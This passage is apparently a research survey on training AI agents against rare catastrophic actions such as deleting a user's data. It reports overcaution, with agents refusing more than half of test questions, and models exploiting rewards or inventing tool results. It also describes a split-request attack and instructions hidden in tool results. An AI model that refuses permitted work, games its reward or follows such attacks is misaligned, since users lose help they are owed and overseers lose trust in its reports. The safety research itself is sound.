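The 81 refusals accounted for nearly all of the improvement in safety, while the 460 hazard demonstrations contributed very little. This may be partly because the test counts any outcome without harm as a success, including a refusal or an accidental failure to do the task. An agent that has learned to stop therefore scores well even when it could have continued safely. Replacing the hazard demonstrations with extra refusals lowered task success by 6.5 points without improving safety, so the demonstrations seem more useful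 for preserving ability. Most of the hazards were attacks by an outsider, so the results provide little evidence about an agent's own careless deletions.

### How large a share?

Other recent projects also add dangerous situations to training. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes small simulated Python environments that start clean and then have attacks injected into them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety environment that includes tool-use tasks and mixes harmless, borderline and harmful requests, so that training discourages both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

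Experiments support keeping harmless material in the training data, though they tested reasoning models that do not act through tools. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), training on harmful prompts alone led the model to exploit the reward, while adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found that removing general reasoning tasks from safety training reduced the model's general ability without making it safer.

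The clearest test of how often to show such situations comes from agents that search for information. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with group-relative reinforcement learning and made between 0% and 30% of its practice questions unanswerable, so that the agent would learn to admit when it can't find an answer. One set of agents went straight into reinforcement learning, while the other first learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching successfully.

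| Unanswerable share | Refused, no prior examples | Correct, no prior examples | Refused, with examples | Correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

When the agent trained without prior examples, making 10% of the practice questions unanswerable did no damage, but at 30% it refused more than half the test questions and got far fewer right. Jiang and colleagues had warned of this overcaution. The agent can't always tell in advance whether a question has an answer, so it learns from how often practice questions had none. With prior examples, the same questions had almost no effect, probably because these agents had learned to answer every time and so almost never tried refusing, which left almost no refusals for training to reinforce.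 A share of difficult cases that makes one agent overcautious can therefore have almost no effect on another.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by varying the reward by question. They estimated how often the model could answer each question and gave a larger reward for refusing those it usually got wrong, adjusting the reward if the agent began to refuse too often. Starting from the agent with prior examples, this raised the share of its answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

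## How can an agent be placed in dangerous states it would not reach by itself?

Adding a hazard to a practice task helps only if the agent reaches it. Suppose a cleanup becomes dangerous only after the agent has misread a configuration file, which happens in 1 of 10,000 attempts. A developer could assign that cleanup 1,000 times and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous step. The developer can instead intervene in the rollout by writing the dangerous steps into the agent's history, starting the rollout on a machine that is already in a dangerous state, or making the agent's choices more random.

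### Prefills and resets

To prefill a rollout, the developer takes or writes a transcript that leads towards harm, cuts it at a chosen step and gives the agent everything before the cut as if it were the agent's own work. The agent then continues, usually several times from the same cut, and the grader scores the continuations.

With a reset, the developer puts a sandbox into a hazardous state, saves a copy and restores that copy at the start of every rollout, so the agent's commands have real effects from the first step. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this approach for testing. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 scenarios in which an Ubuntu computer starts in a harmful state and the agent has to return it to a safe one. Full marks require more than reaching a safe state, because users also care about side effects and whether the harm could happen again.

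The agent's inserted history has to match the state of the sandbox. If the history shows that the agent deleted a folder but the folder is still there, the first file listing will reveal the mismatch. Running the inserted commands in the sandbox avoids this. *The Cost of Failure* also found that agents' behaviour was sensitive to errors left in their history, even when the state of the environment was kept fixed.

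### Which steps should receive gradient?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete a project's temporary files. In the prefilled history, the agent has listed the folders and then deleted `data`, which held the user's measurements, instead of `tmp`. The machine returned no error, and the agent plans to delete old backups next. The agent should stop deleting, check what is missing and whether a copy exists, and report the mistake to the user. The grader gives a score of 1 for doing this and 0 for deleting anything else or reporting success.

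Write $x$ for the task, $h$ for the inserted steps and $z$ for the agent's continuation. The log-probability of the whole transcript is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(h,z\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,h).$$

The second-to-last term covers the mistake, and the last term covers what the agent did after it. If training includes both, a positive advantage for a good recovery also makes deleting `data` more likely. Masking the inserted steps prevents this by computing the gradient only on the agent's own continuation. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) does this in supervised training on corrected mistakes, where masking is especially important because supervised training raises the probability of everything it includes.

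In group-relative training, the updates to an inserted action can happen to cancel. If two of eight continuations recover from an inserted deletion, their advantages are +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. All eight share the deletion, so the advantages applied to it sum to zero. But some software divides each rollout's update by its length. If the recoveries are 200 tokens long and the failures 400, the recoveries get twice as much weight relative to the failures, and training makes the deletion more likely.

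The machine's replies need masking too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool. In the example, the agent might make up a reassuring file listing. According to the guide, the training loss keeps falling smoothly while this happens, so nothing alerts the developer.

Masking the inserted steps is not always right. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) trains on them along with the model's own steps, but its inserted steps come from reference solutions that the model is meant to learn to produce.

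### Recovering from danger and staying out of it

With the deletion masked, the agent learns what to do once `data` is gone, but gets no direct information about whether to delete it. To teach that, the developer has to end the history one step earlier, when both folders still exist and the agent is about to choose.

| Intervention | Who takes the harmful step? | What the agent practises |
|---|---|---|
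| Prefill or reset just before the harmful step | The agent, if it errs | Staying out of danger |
| Prefill or reset just after the harmful step | The developer | Recovery |
| Higher temperature | The agent | Both, if its output still makes sense |

Recovery is of limited use after an email to every customer or a payment to a stranger, so starting the agent before the mistake matters more. But this only addresses how rarely the agent reaches the dangerous state, so it helps little if the agent hardly ever picks the wrong folder once it is there.

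The developer can make the error more common by also inserting faulty reasoning, such as a note that `data` holds only temporary files. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from them. The four models' average rate of safe answers to harmful requests fell from about 58% to 37%. An agent trained with the faulty note already inserted learns to reject it, but may not learn to avoid writing it.

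Learning to recover can also weaken the incentive to stay out of danger. Suppose the grader gives full marks for a recovery. An agent that recovers 20% of the time loses an average of 0.8 points by deleting `data`, but one that recovers 95% of the time loses only 0.05. The second agent's incentive to avoid the mistake is one-sixteenth as strong. In ordinary rollouts, the developer should therefore reward an agent less for recovering from a mistake than for avoiding it.

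### What a higher temperature does

An agent sampled at a higher temperature still chooses every step itself, so no history has to be invented. Each logit is divided by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, which raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so at $T=2$ every ratio becomes its square root.

Suppose a harmful token is a millionth as likely as the top token. At temperature 2 it is a thousandth as likely, which looks like a great improvement. But a language model's vocabulary also contains a vast number of tokens that make no sense at any given point. If there are 100,000 of them, each $10^{-8}$ times as likely as the top token, the relative weights change as follows:

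| | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful token | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 junk tokens together | 0.001 | 10 |

At temperature 2, the weights add up to about 11, so about 91% of the tokens drawn are junk. The harmful token's actual probability rises to only 1 in 11,000. If every position were like this, the chance of writing ten tokens without junk would be about 1 in 26 billion, so the agent would hardly ever complete a valid command, harmful or not.

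A milder setting of $T=1.2$ makes the harmful token about ten times as likely, but only about 12% of 100-token passages are free of junk. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position would remove most of the junk. It would also keep the harmful token in this example, where it ranks second, but a real harmful token may rank far lower. Training a proposal to produce harmful actions addresses action rarity more selectively.

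### Does practice at recovering carry over?

Peng and colleagues used a method called RECAP to train models to recover from misleading reasoning inserted at the start of their responses. The inserted reasoning leaned towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depended on the final answer, and the gradient was computed only on the text the model wrote after the inserted reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers to 72.9% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark after ordinary reinforcement learning, and to 88.75% after RECAP, even though the test included no inserted reasoning. RECAP also made the model more likely to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

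Prefilling half of the harmful requests in training gave the best balance. When every harmful request had a prefill, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself and did worse than when a smaller share had one. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting nothing, probably because the model could earn the reward by following that reasoning.

In mathematics, training a model to continue from a prefix can also change what it does without one. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a correct solution to problems that they almost never solved. Training only on these prefixed problems improved performance on the originals. On one problem, the prefixes often relied on a particular theorem, and the model gradually stopped using that theorem, even when it started from scratch. A bad habit in an inserted history might fade in the same way. However,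 their proof that the best policy with prefixes is also the best without them requires the prefixes to come from correct solutions, so it does not cover a history in which the agent has deleted the user's data.

These results concern written reasoning, but *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also tested actions, using ALFWorld's household tasks, which measure competence rather than safety. A seven-billion-parameter agent was trained to complete tasks after a much smaller model had taken the first steps. To keep a mix of successes and failures, the algorithm increased the number of these first steps when more than 75% of attempts succeeded and reduced it when fewer did. The trained agent succeeded in 96.3% of familiar environments and 88.1% of new ones, compared with 80.7% and 79.9% after ordinary GRPO.

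Some developers do the opposite and remove mistakes from the training data. In *CLEANER* (2026), when a tool call fails, the agent writes a corrected call, and if the correction works, it replaces the failed call in the recorded rollout. This is meant to reinforce sound reasoning instead of a cycle of errors and repairs. It makes sense for a mistyped command, but an agent trained only on cleaned-up histories gets no practice in responding to a serious mistake.

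### Learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

RECAP takes its bad beginnings from other models and prepares them in advance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, published in May, collect them from the model during training:

1. The model responds to a practice prompt by writing out its reasoning and then a final answer.
2. A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning according to whether the text up to that point is safe. Two unsafe labels in a row mark the reasoning as a failure.
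3. The algorithm cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores it with its prompt in a buffer of 256 entries. Once the buffer is full, each new entry replaces the oldest, so that the buffer follows the model's current mistakes.
4. New rollouts start from stored entries if there are any and from ordinary prompts if there are none. The model writes 16 continuations of each, and only the new text receives gradient.
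5. Continuations of stored entries never go into the buffer themselves, which prevents errors from piling up on earlier errors.

An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is safe and, when the prompt is harmless, doesn't refuse. All other answers earn 0. The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt scores the same.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. They compared the method with DAPO alone, with RECAP and with two kinds of supervised training on examples of safe reasoning, STAR-1 and SafeChain. RECAP's code was not yet public, so they had to write their own version. These are the percentages of safe answers on WildJailbreak, as judged by a model that had played no part in training:

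| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.0 |
| SafeChain | 59.6 | 64.0 | 66.8 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| DAPO | 70.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| RECAP | 74.9 | 93.0 | 80.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 |

Self-ReSET also came first on the three other sets of disguised harmful requests for all three models. On openly harmful requests it had no consistent lead, and STAR-1 did better with the Qwen-7B model. The models trained with Self-ReSET still answered at least 96% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the gains did not come from refusing everything. Their mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose.

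A harder test started the models from unsafe reasoning. Given the first 50 tokens of that reasoning, the Qwen-7B model recovered 74.8% of the time, compared with 38.9% for RECAP and 31.3% for DAPO. Given all of it, the model recovered only 39.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% and 11.5%. Qwen3-8B recovered much more often, 87.7% of the time from the first 50 tokens and 81.1% from the full reasoning. When the unsafe reasoning was disguised as harmless, the two DeepSeek models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

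The guard limits what the model can learn from. In a check on 2,935 partial chains of reasoning, GPT-4o judged 94.2% of those the guard flagged to be unsafe, but the guard missed about a third of the unsafe ones.

Xu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for using a model's own errors. In their mathematics experiments, errors from a smaller model led to an average score of 42.2, compared with 40.7 for the trained model's own errors. But they collected the trained model's errors only once, before training, and the model soon learned to overcome them. Self-ReSET keeps collecting new errors, which may explain why its results differ.

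Self-ReSET depends on the model failing often. The untrained models gave unsafe answers to about half of the WildJailbreak prompts, so there were many failures to store in the buffer. Three passes over 3,000 prompts with 16 attempts each make 144,000 rollouts. In that many rollouts, an agent that deletes a database once in a million would do so 0.14 times on average, and the buffer would probably stay empty. The results also cover only reasoning and answers, not tool actions.

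### Safe actions after a multi-turn history

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) uses agent histories to train safe tool actions. It studies a malicious user who spreads a destructive request over several messages, so that no single message reveals the whole plan. For example, the user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for another that returns the path to the whole disk, and finally asks the agent to run the two together.

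Dai and colleagues ran such conversations with an ordinary agent and saved each history just before the agent responded to the last message. They discarded histories in which the harm had already happened. To get a safe action for each remaining history, they gave the same model the whole request in one plain message, which made the danger easier to recognise, and kept responses that validly ended the task. They then trained the model to give that response after the original history, in which the request was scattered across messages.

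The loss covered only the safe response. If the model already stopped correctly, training corrected nothing. If it decided to stop but didn't issue a valid stop command, training corrected only the command. The model's original weights stayed frozen. A small trained add-on read the history before each action and passed the model eight vectors that influenced its choice. A further term in the loss discouraged changes to behaviour on harmless tasks.

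Training used 55 tasks, all involving a file system. The tests included 295 tasks in eight other environments, such as databases, a command line and online shops. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded there:

| Model | No defence | MAGE | Trained add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

MAGE is a rival defence in which a separate model keeps notes on the conversation and judges each action. The protected agents actively stopped in 86% to 98% of these tasks, so most of the improvement did not come from agents breaking down. This is strong evidence that a safe action learned with one set of tools can transfer to others. The agents refused none of 50 harmless tasks, though a sample that small is compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 6%.

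The add-on was less effective against instructions hidden in tool results. With Qwen3.5-9B, it cut the success rate of these attacks from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced the rate to 1.2% but made the agent considerably less useful.

Dai and colleagues' method teaches an agent to avoid the last harmful step, but not to recover. It uses supervised examples, so the agent doesn't have to discover the safe action by trial and error. They designed it for malicious requests, where ending the task is the right response. In the cleanup example, though, an agent about to delete `data` should abandon that command but still clear `tmp`. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem by turning a tool agent's own failures into repaired examples that are both safe and useful. Like Self-ReSET, it needs failures to work from.

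### Inserted histories may look wrong

An agent may notice that it did not write its own history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences on trivial questions, such as indie games versus blockbusters. When asked afterwards whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and raised no false alarms. With more explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

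It also disowned 88% of agent transcripts in which the earlier steps showed serious misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of the same model misbehaving this way for comparison, so this figure may partly reflect a tendency to disown misbehaviour even when it is the model's own. In ordinary coding transcripts, the models relied partly on superficial clues, including hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Claude Opus 4.6 also disowned most of its own successful coding work.

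Models almost never mentioned an inserted turn when simply asked to continue. They often returned to their usual answer without comment, so the insertion may have had an effect even when a model didn't mention it.

During training, the agent may learn to be careful only when its history looks like another model's. If every inserted mistake is in another model's style, the agent can earn the reward by checking those histories and trusting its own. Wang and colleagues found that a model had more trouble detecting text that imitated its own responses, which is a reason to use the agent's own mistakes where they exist. Dai and colleagues found a similar advantage in training on safe responses written by the model itself. None of 30 attacks succeeded after this training, compared with 11 when the safe responses came from an outside model, Kimi-K2.5.

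Developers should also insert histories that contain no mistake, so that the agent doesn't treat every inserted history as a sign of trouble. They can then resample the agent's next steps from real transcripts to test whether it is still cautious outside the constructed examples.

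## Can an agent learn from harmful actions it never takes?

In the cleanup example, the agent might delete `data` instead of `tmp`. If it does so only once in a million tries, training will almost never include the mistake, even if every rollout starts at that choice. The developer can instead write the harmful command and have the training algorithm make the agent less likely to choose it, without the agent ever choosing the command or anyone running it.

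### A push that doesn't shrink with rarity

On-policy training with a penalty of 1 pushes the harmful action's logit by an average of only $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the action's probability.

A supplied action is in the batch however improbable it is. If the algorithm lowers its log-probability directly, the push on its logit $z$ is

$$-\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=-(1-p)\approx-1.$$

Since $dp/dz\approx p$, as before, $dp/dt\approx-p$ and

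$$p(t)\approx p_0\,e^{-t}.$$

Halving the probability now takes $\ln 2$, or 0.69, units of training, whatever the starting point:

| Change in the probability of the harmful action | On-policy, penalty of 1 | Supplied action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 units | 0.69 units |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 units | 0.69 units |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 999,000,000 units | 6.9 units |

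As in the earlier softmax example, this assumes that only the harmful action's logit changes and that the agent is already in the dangerous state. The developer therefore also has to put the agent in that state, for instance with a prefill or a reset.

### Ways to use a supplied action

Researchers call the direct method gradient ascent, because it runs ordinary supervised training in reverse. They often use it for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the algorithm can always improve its objective by lowering the probability further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the updates stay equally strong when the probability is already close to zero, and that the model's general usefulness soon collapses.

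Unlikelihood training, a bounded alternative, raises $\log(1-p)$ instead of lowering $\log p$. The gradient on the action's logit is then only $-p$, the same as in on-policy training, so supplying the harmful action no longer speeds up learning. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent over unlikelihood training for this reason.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a better compromise. It compares the action's current probability with its probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under a saved copy of the model, and minimises

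$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes more stable unlearning to this lower bound. Its push equals the gradient-ascent push times $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio in the formula. At the start $\rho=1$, so even a one-in-a-million action gets the full push. Once the action is a thousand times rarer than at the start, the factor is 0.002 with $\beta=1$ and 0.67 with $\beta=0.1$.

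Preference training supplies a safe action $a^+$ along with the harmful one, $a^-$. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, where

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}.$$

At the start, $m=0$, and the pushes on the safe and harmful logits are $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, no matter how rare either action is. Both pushes shrink as the gap between the two actions widens.

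The developer could also supply only the safe action and train the agent to imitate it. This is stable, but the log-likelihood gradient on the harmful action's logit is again only $-p$. The harmful action becomes less likely mainly because the safe action's logit rises.

Finally, the developer could treat the supplied action as a sample from a proposal distribution and apply an importance weight. If the proposal distribution deletes `data` half the time, each deletion has a weight of 0.000002. As with corrected oversampling of tasks, this makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't speed up learning on average.

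These are the pushes on the harmful action's logit when $p$ is one in a million:

| Method | Push |
|---|---|
| On-policy penalty of 1, average per rollout | −0.000001 |
| Gradient ascent | −1 |
| Unlikelihood | −0.000001 |
| NPO | −1 at first |
| DPO with $\beta=0.1$ | −0.05 at first |
| Imitating the safe action | −0.000001 |
| Importance weight, per harmful sample | −0.000002 |
| Importance weight with ratio clipping | 0 |

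The last row is zero because a ratio of 0.000002 is far below the clipping limit, usually about 0.8. A developer can avoid this by using the agent's own starting probability as the denominator, as if the agent had chosen the action itself. The ratio then starts at 1, and each batch can lower the probability by about 20% before clipping stops it. At that rate, halving the probability takes about three batches, and making it a thousand times smaller takes about 31. But this method drops the correction for how the action was chosen, so the agent trains as though it made the mistake much more often than it does.

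### Stability or speed

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on school mathematics. They trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own answers, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Training without correction worked at first, but by the end most of the model's answers were degenerate. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and their new method, TOPR, did best. TOPR applies the full update for each correct answer and multiplies the update for each wrong answer by its importance weight, capped at 1.

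Training without the bad answers was also stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. Accuracy was highest when good answers made up only about 10–20% of the effective training data.

However, Le Roux and colleagues also proved that the objective is bounded only if the weight on a bad sample can shrink to zero. This is fine in mathematics, where a wrong answer no longer matters once the model stops giving it, but not for an action like deleting a database, which would have almost no weight from the start if its probability were one in a million. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) makes a similar choice for an agent that operates mobile apps, applying a PPO-like cut-off only to negative updates.

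### Where the probability goes

Lowering one action's probability also changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose an agent clears `tmp` without looking inside 60% of the time, lists its contents first 40% of the time, and deletes `data` once in a million. If each action has its own logit, gradient updates that make deleting `data` less likely also raise the other two logits, each in proportion to its action's probability. By the time deleting `data` is a thousand times rarer, the 60/40 split has become about 93/7, so the agent is more careless with `tmp`. This happens because each update raises the more likely action's logit more. The probability taken from deleting `data` is too small to account for the change.

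Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier and proposes pushing a rejected response's probability down less strongly once it is very low. That would protect the other actions but give up the strong signal for rare harm. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the effect is worse for unlikely responses that the model didn't write. It also reports that making those responses more likely before preference training reduces the effect, but for a catastrophic action this would mean first teaching the agent to do it.

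In unlearning, the removed answer often returns in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about invented people. After gradient ascent, the model answered one question by repeating the word "always". This output got a perfect score on three standard measures of forgetting. After negative preference optimization (NPO), the model no longer gave its original sentence about which language one invented author wrote in, but it still answered, "She mainly writes in English." *ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar "probability seesaw", in which suppressing the top token can make another sensitive token more likely, and further suppression spreads probability over random tokens. An agent trained not to run one deletion command might likewise delete the same folder with a different command.

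Li and colleagues got better results by also suppressing the model's most confident answers to the same questions. Like NPO, this brought a seven-billion-parameter model close to random guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score only from 58% to 54%, whereas NPO lowered it to 44%. The method doesn't transfer directly to rare catastrophes, because an agent's most confident actions in a dangerous state are mostly safe, so the developer needs a way to find the unlikely harmful ones.

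### Damage to useful actions

A harmful command can share most of its tokens with a useful one. Suppose the agent starts with `rm -r`, the command for deleting a folder, 60% of the time, and then almost always writes `tmp`. Gradient ascent on the whole command `rm -r data` makes both `rm -r` and `data` less likely. If each choice has two options and its own logits, the chance of starting with `rm -r` falls from 60% to 0.7% by the time `data` is a thousand times less likely to follow it. The agent has then almost stopped deleting folders, including `tmp`, which the user wanted deleted. Masking the shared tokens, so that only `data` receives gradient, avoids this.

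Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found the same kind of damage in agents that answer questions by searching. These agents learned from their own rollouts, but training still penalised every action in a failed rollout. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts began with a search that found the same documents as one in a successful rollout. The probability of correct actions fell slowly while the reward was still rising, then dropped sharply after about step 120, and the agent began to write nonsense. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) had already described a milder form in single-answer tasks, where the probability of a correct answer barely rises or even falls.

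Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies when an action's overall probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible for the fall. This prevented the collapse and, compared with ordinary GRPO, improved average scores by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### When preference pairs backfire

Each preference pair contains a safe action and a harmful one, but DPO trains the model only to make the safe action more likely relative to the harmful one. The probability of both can fall, as long as the harmful action's falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models to prefer one single-word answer over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

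They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training was meant to make one refusal more likely while making a similar one less likely. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representations raised the refusal rate instead. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the problem, so a developer can't identify the bad pairs just by comparing their text.

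For agents, both actions should also follow the same history. *SafeBranch* (2026) studies embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. It pairs a safe and an unsafe action at the same decision point. When the pairs were instead whole rollouts from separate attempts, the agents stayed close to their untrained performance, even if both rollouts completed the task. The preference was spread over many situations instead of being concentrated on the one dangerous choice.

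*Agentic-DPO* (2026) also compares actions in the same state. It pairs an expert's action with one sampled from the agent being trained. This is easy to do, but the sampled action will almost never be a one-in-a-million mistake. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored 3,888 rollouts from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness, and kept only pairs at least two points apart on the relevant measure. When that measure is safety, the rule excludes pairs of equally safe rollouts, but the rollouts in the remaining pairs don't have to share a decision point.

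### A second model that looks for failures

All these methods need someone to supply the harmful actions. In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues introduced RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), which trains a second language model to find harmful actions.

It first defines a target distribution in which bad outputs are common. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$,

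$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The exponential gives more weight to outputs with low rewards, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens this effect. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −5, and every other output has a reward of +5. With $\beta=2$, the harmful output's probability is multiplied by $e^{20}$ relative to the rest, so it makes up 99.8% of the target. The factor $\pi_\theta$ gives more weight to the bad outputs that the current model is most likely to produce, so the target shifts to other bad outputs as the model improves.

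Nobody can sample directly from this target, so the second model learns to approximate it. This is the proposal, $q$, and it can start as a copy of the main model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm weights each output by $\sigma_\theta/q$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It uses the weighted outputs to bring the proposal closer to the target.
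4. The main model writes its own outputs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. The algorithm updates the main model using both sets.

The weights correct towards the target, where harmful outputs are common, so they don't shrink a rare output back to a millionth of its strength. (They would if they corrected back to the main model, as they do when *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an unsafe version of a model to estimate failure rates.)

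The proposal has to cover many kinds of failure. If it found one bad output and repeated it, the main model would learn to avoid only that one. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal to minimise the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\sigma_\theta\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which becomes large if the proposal gives little probability to something common in the target. Swapping $\sigma_\theta$ and $q$ would tolerate a proposal that had found only one type of failure.

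The main model's weights then move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(r-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which keeps the average reward high. The second is gradient ascent on the bad outputs, with strength $\alpha$. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best, and much larger values lowered the average reward too far.

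An earlier version used the ordinary policy gradient for the second part too, with the average reward of the bad outputs as the baseline. It failed because the least bad of those outputs scored above average, so training made them more likely.

### From two tokens to a hundred

The small experiment mentioned earlier trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to continue the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier gave the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. The standard methods, PPO and REINFORCE (another policy-gradient algorithm), levelled off, while RePULSe kept lowering the probability of bad outputs throughout training and finished much lower, with almost the same average reward. The text was poor, and typical outputs near the end were "member member" and "contributor contributor". A penalty for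 drifting from the original model made the outputs more varied.

Two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial ones:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Output counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Test outputs per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
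| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds by reading outputs, and kept them low so that text that was only nonsensical or irrelevant would usually not count. They compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, a version of REINFORCE that exaggerated low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the main model as its own proposal.

RePULSe needs two sets of outputs per step. Every method got the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. Each method ran with several settings, which gives a curve of its best trade-offs between average reward (after the penalty for drift) and the rate of bad outputs. In the first test, RePULSe had the better curve where bad outputs were rarest, and it also did better in the second test. The version without a separate proposal did worse, which is good evidence that learning to find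 failures helps beyond penalising them more.

Models trained with RePULSe also seemed to resist attacks that add an optimised string of text to a harmful request. This evidence is weaker, since it comes from only ten prompts.

### How far this is from a deployed agent

Even the 100-token outputs are far shorter than an agent's rollout, and none of the models used tools. Over hundreds of steps, the importance weights would also become very uneven. The failures were much more common than one in a million. Zhao and colleagues ran a second comparison on the worst 0.01% of outputs in the first test and the worst 0.3% in the second, choosing these fractions to match the thresholds. This suggests that bad outputs made up very roughly one in 10,000 outputs in the first test and three in 1,000 in the second.

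RePULSe's advantage depends on the main model being close to the end of its training, when further ordinary updates achieve little. Zhao and colleagues used a fairly strong penalty for drift to reach that point on a small budget. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat the other methods when all made the same number of updates, but it fell far behind when the others made twice as many.

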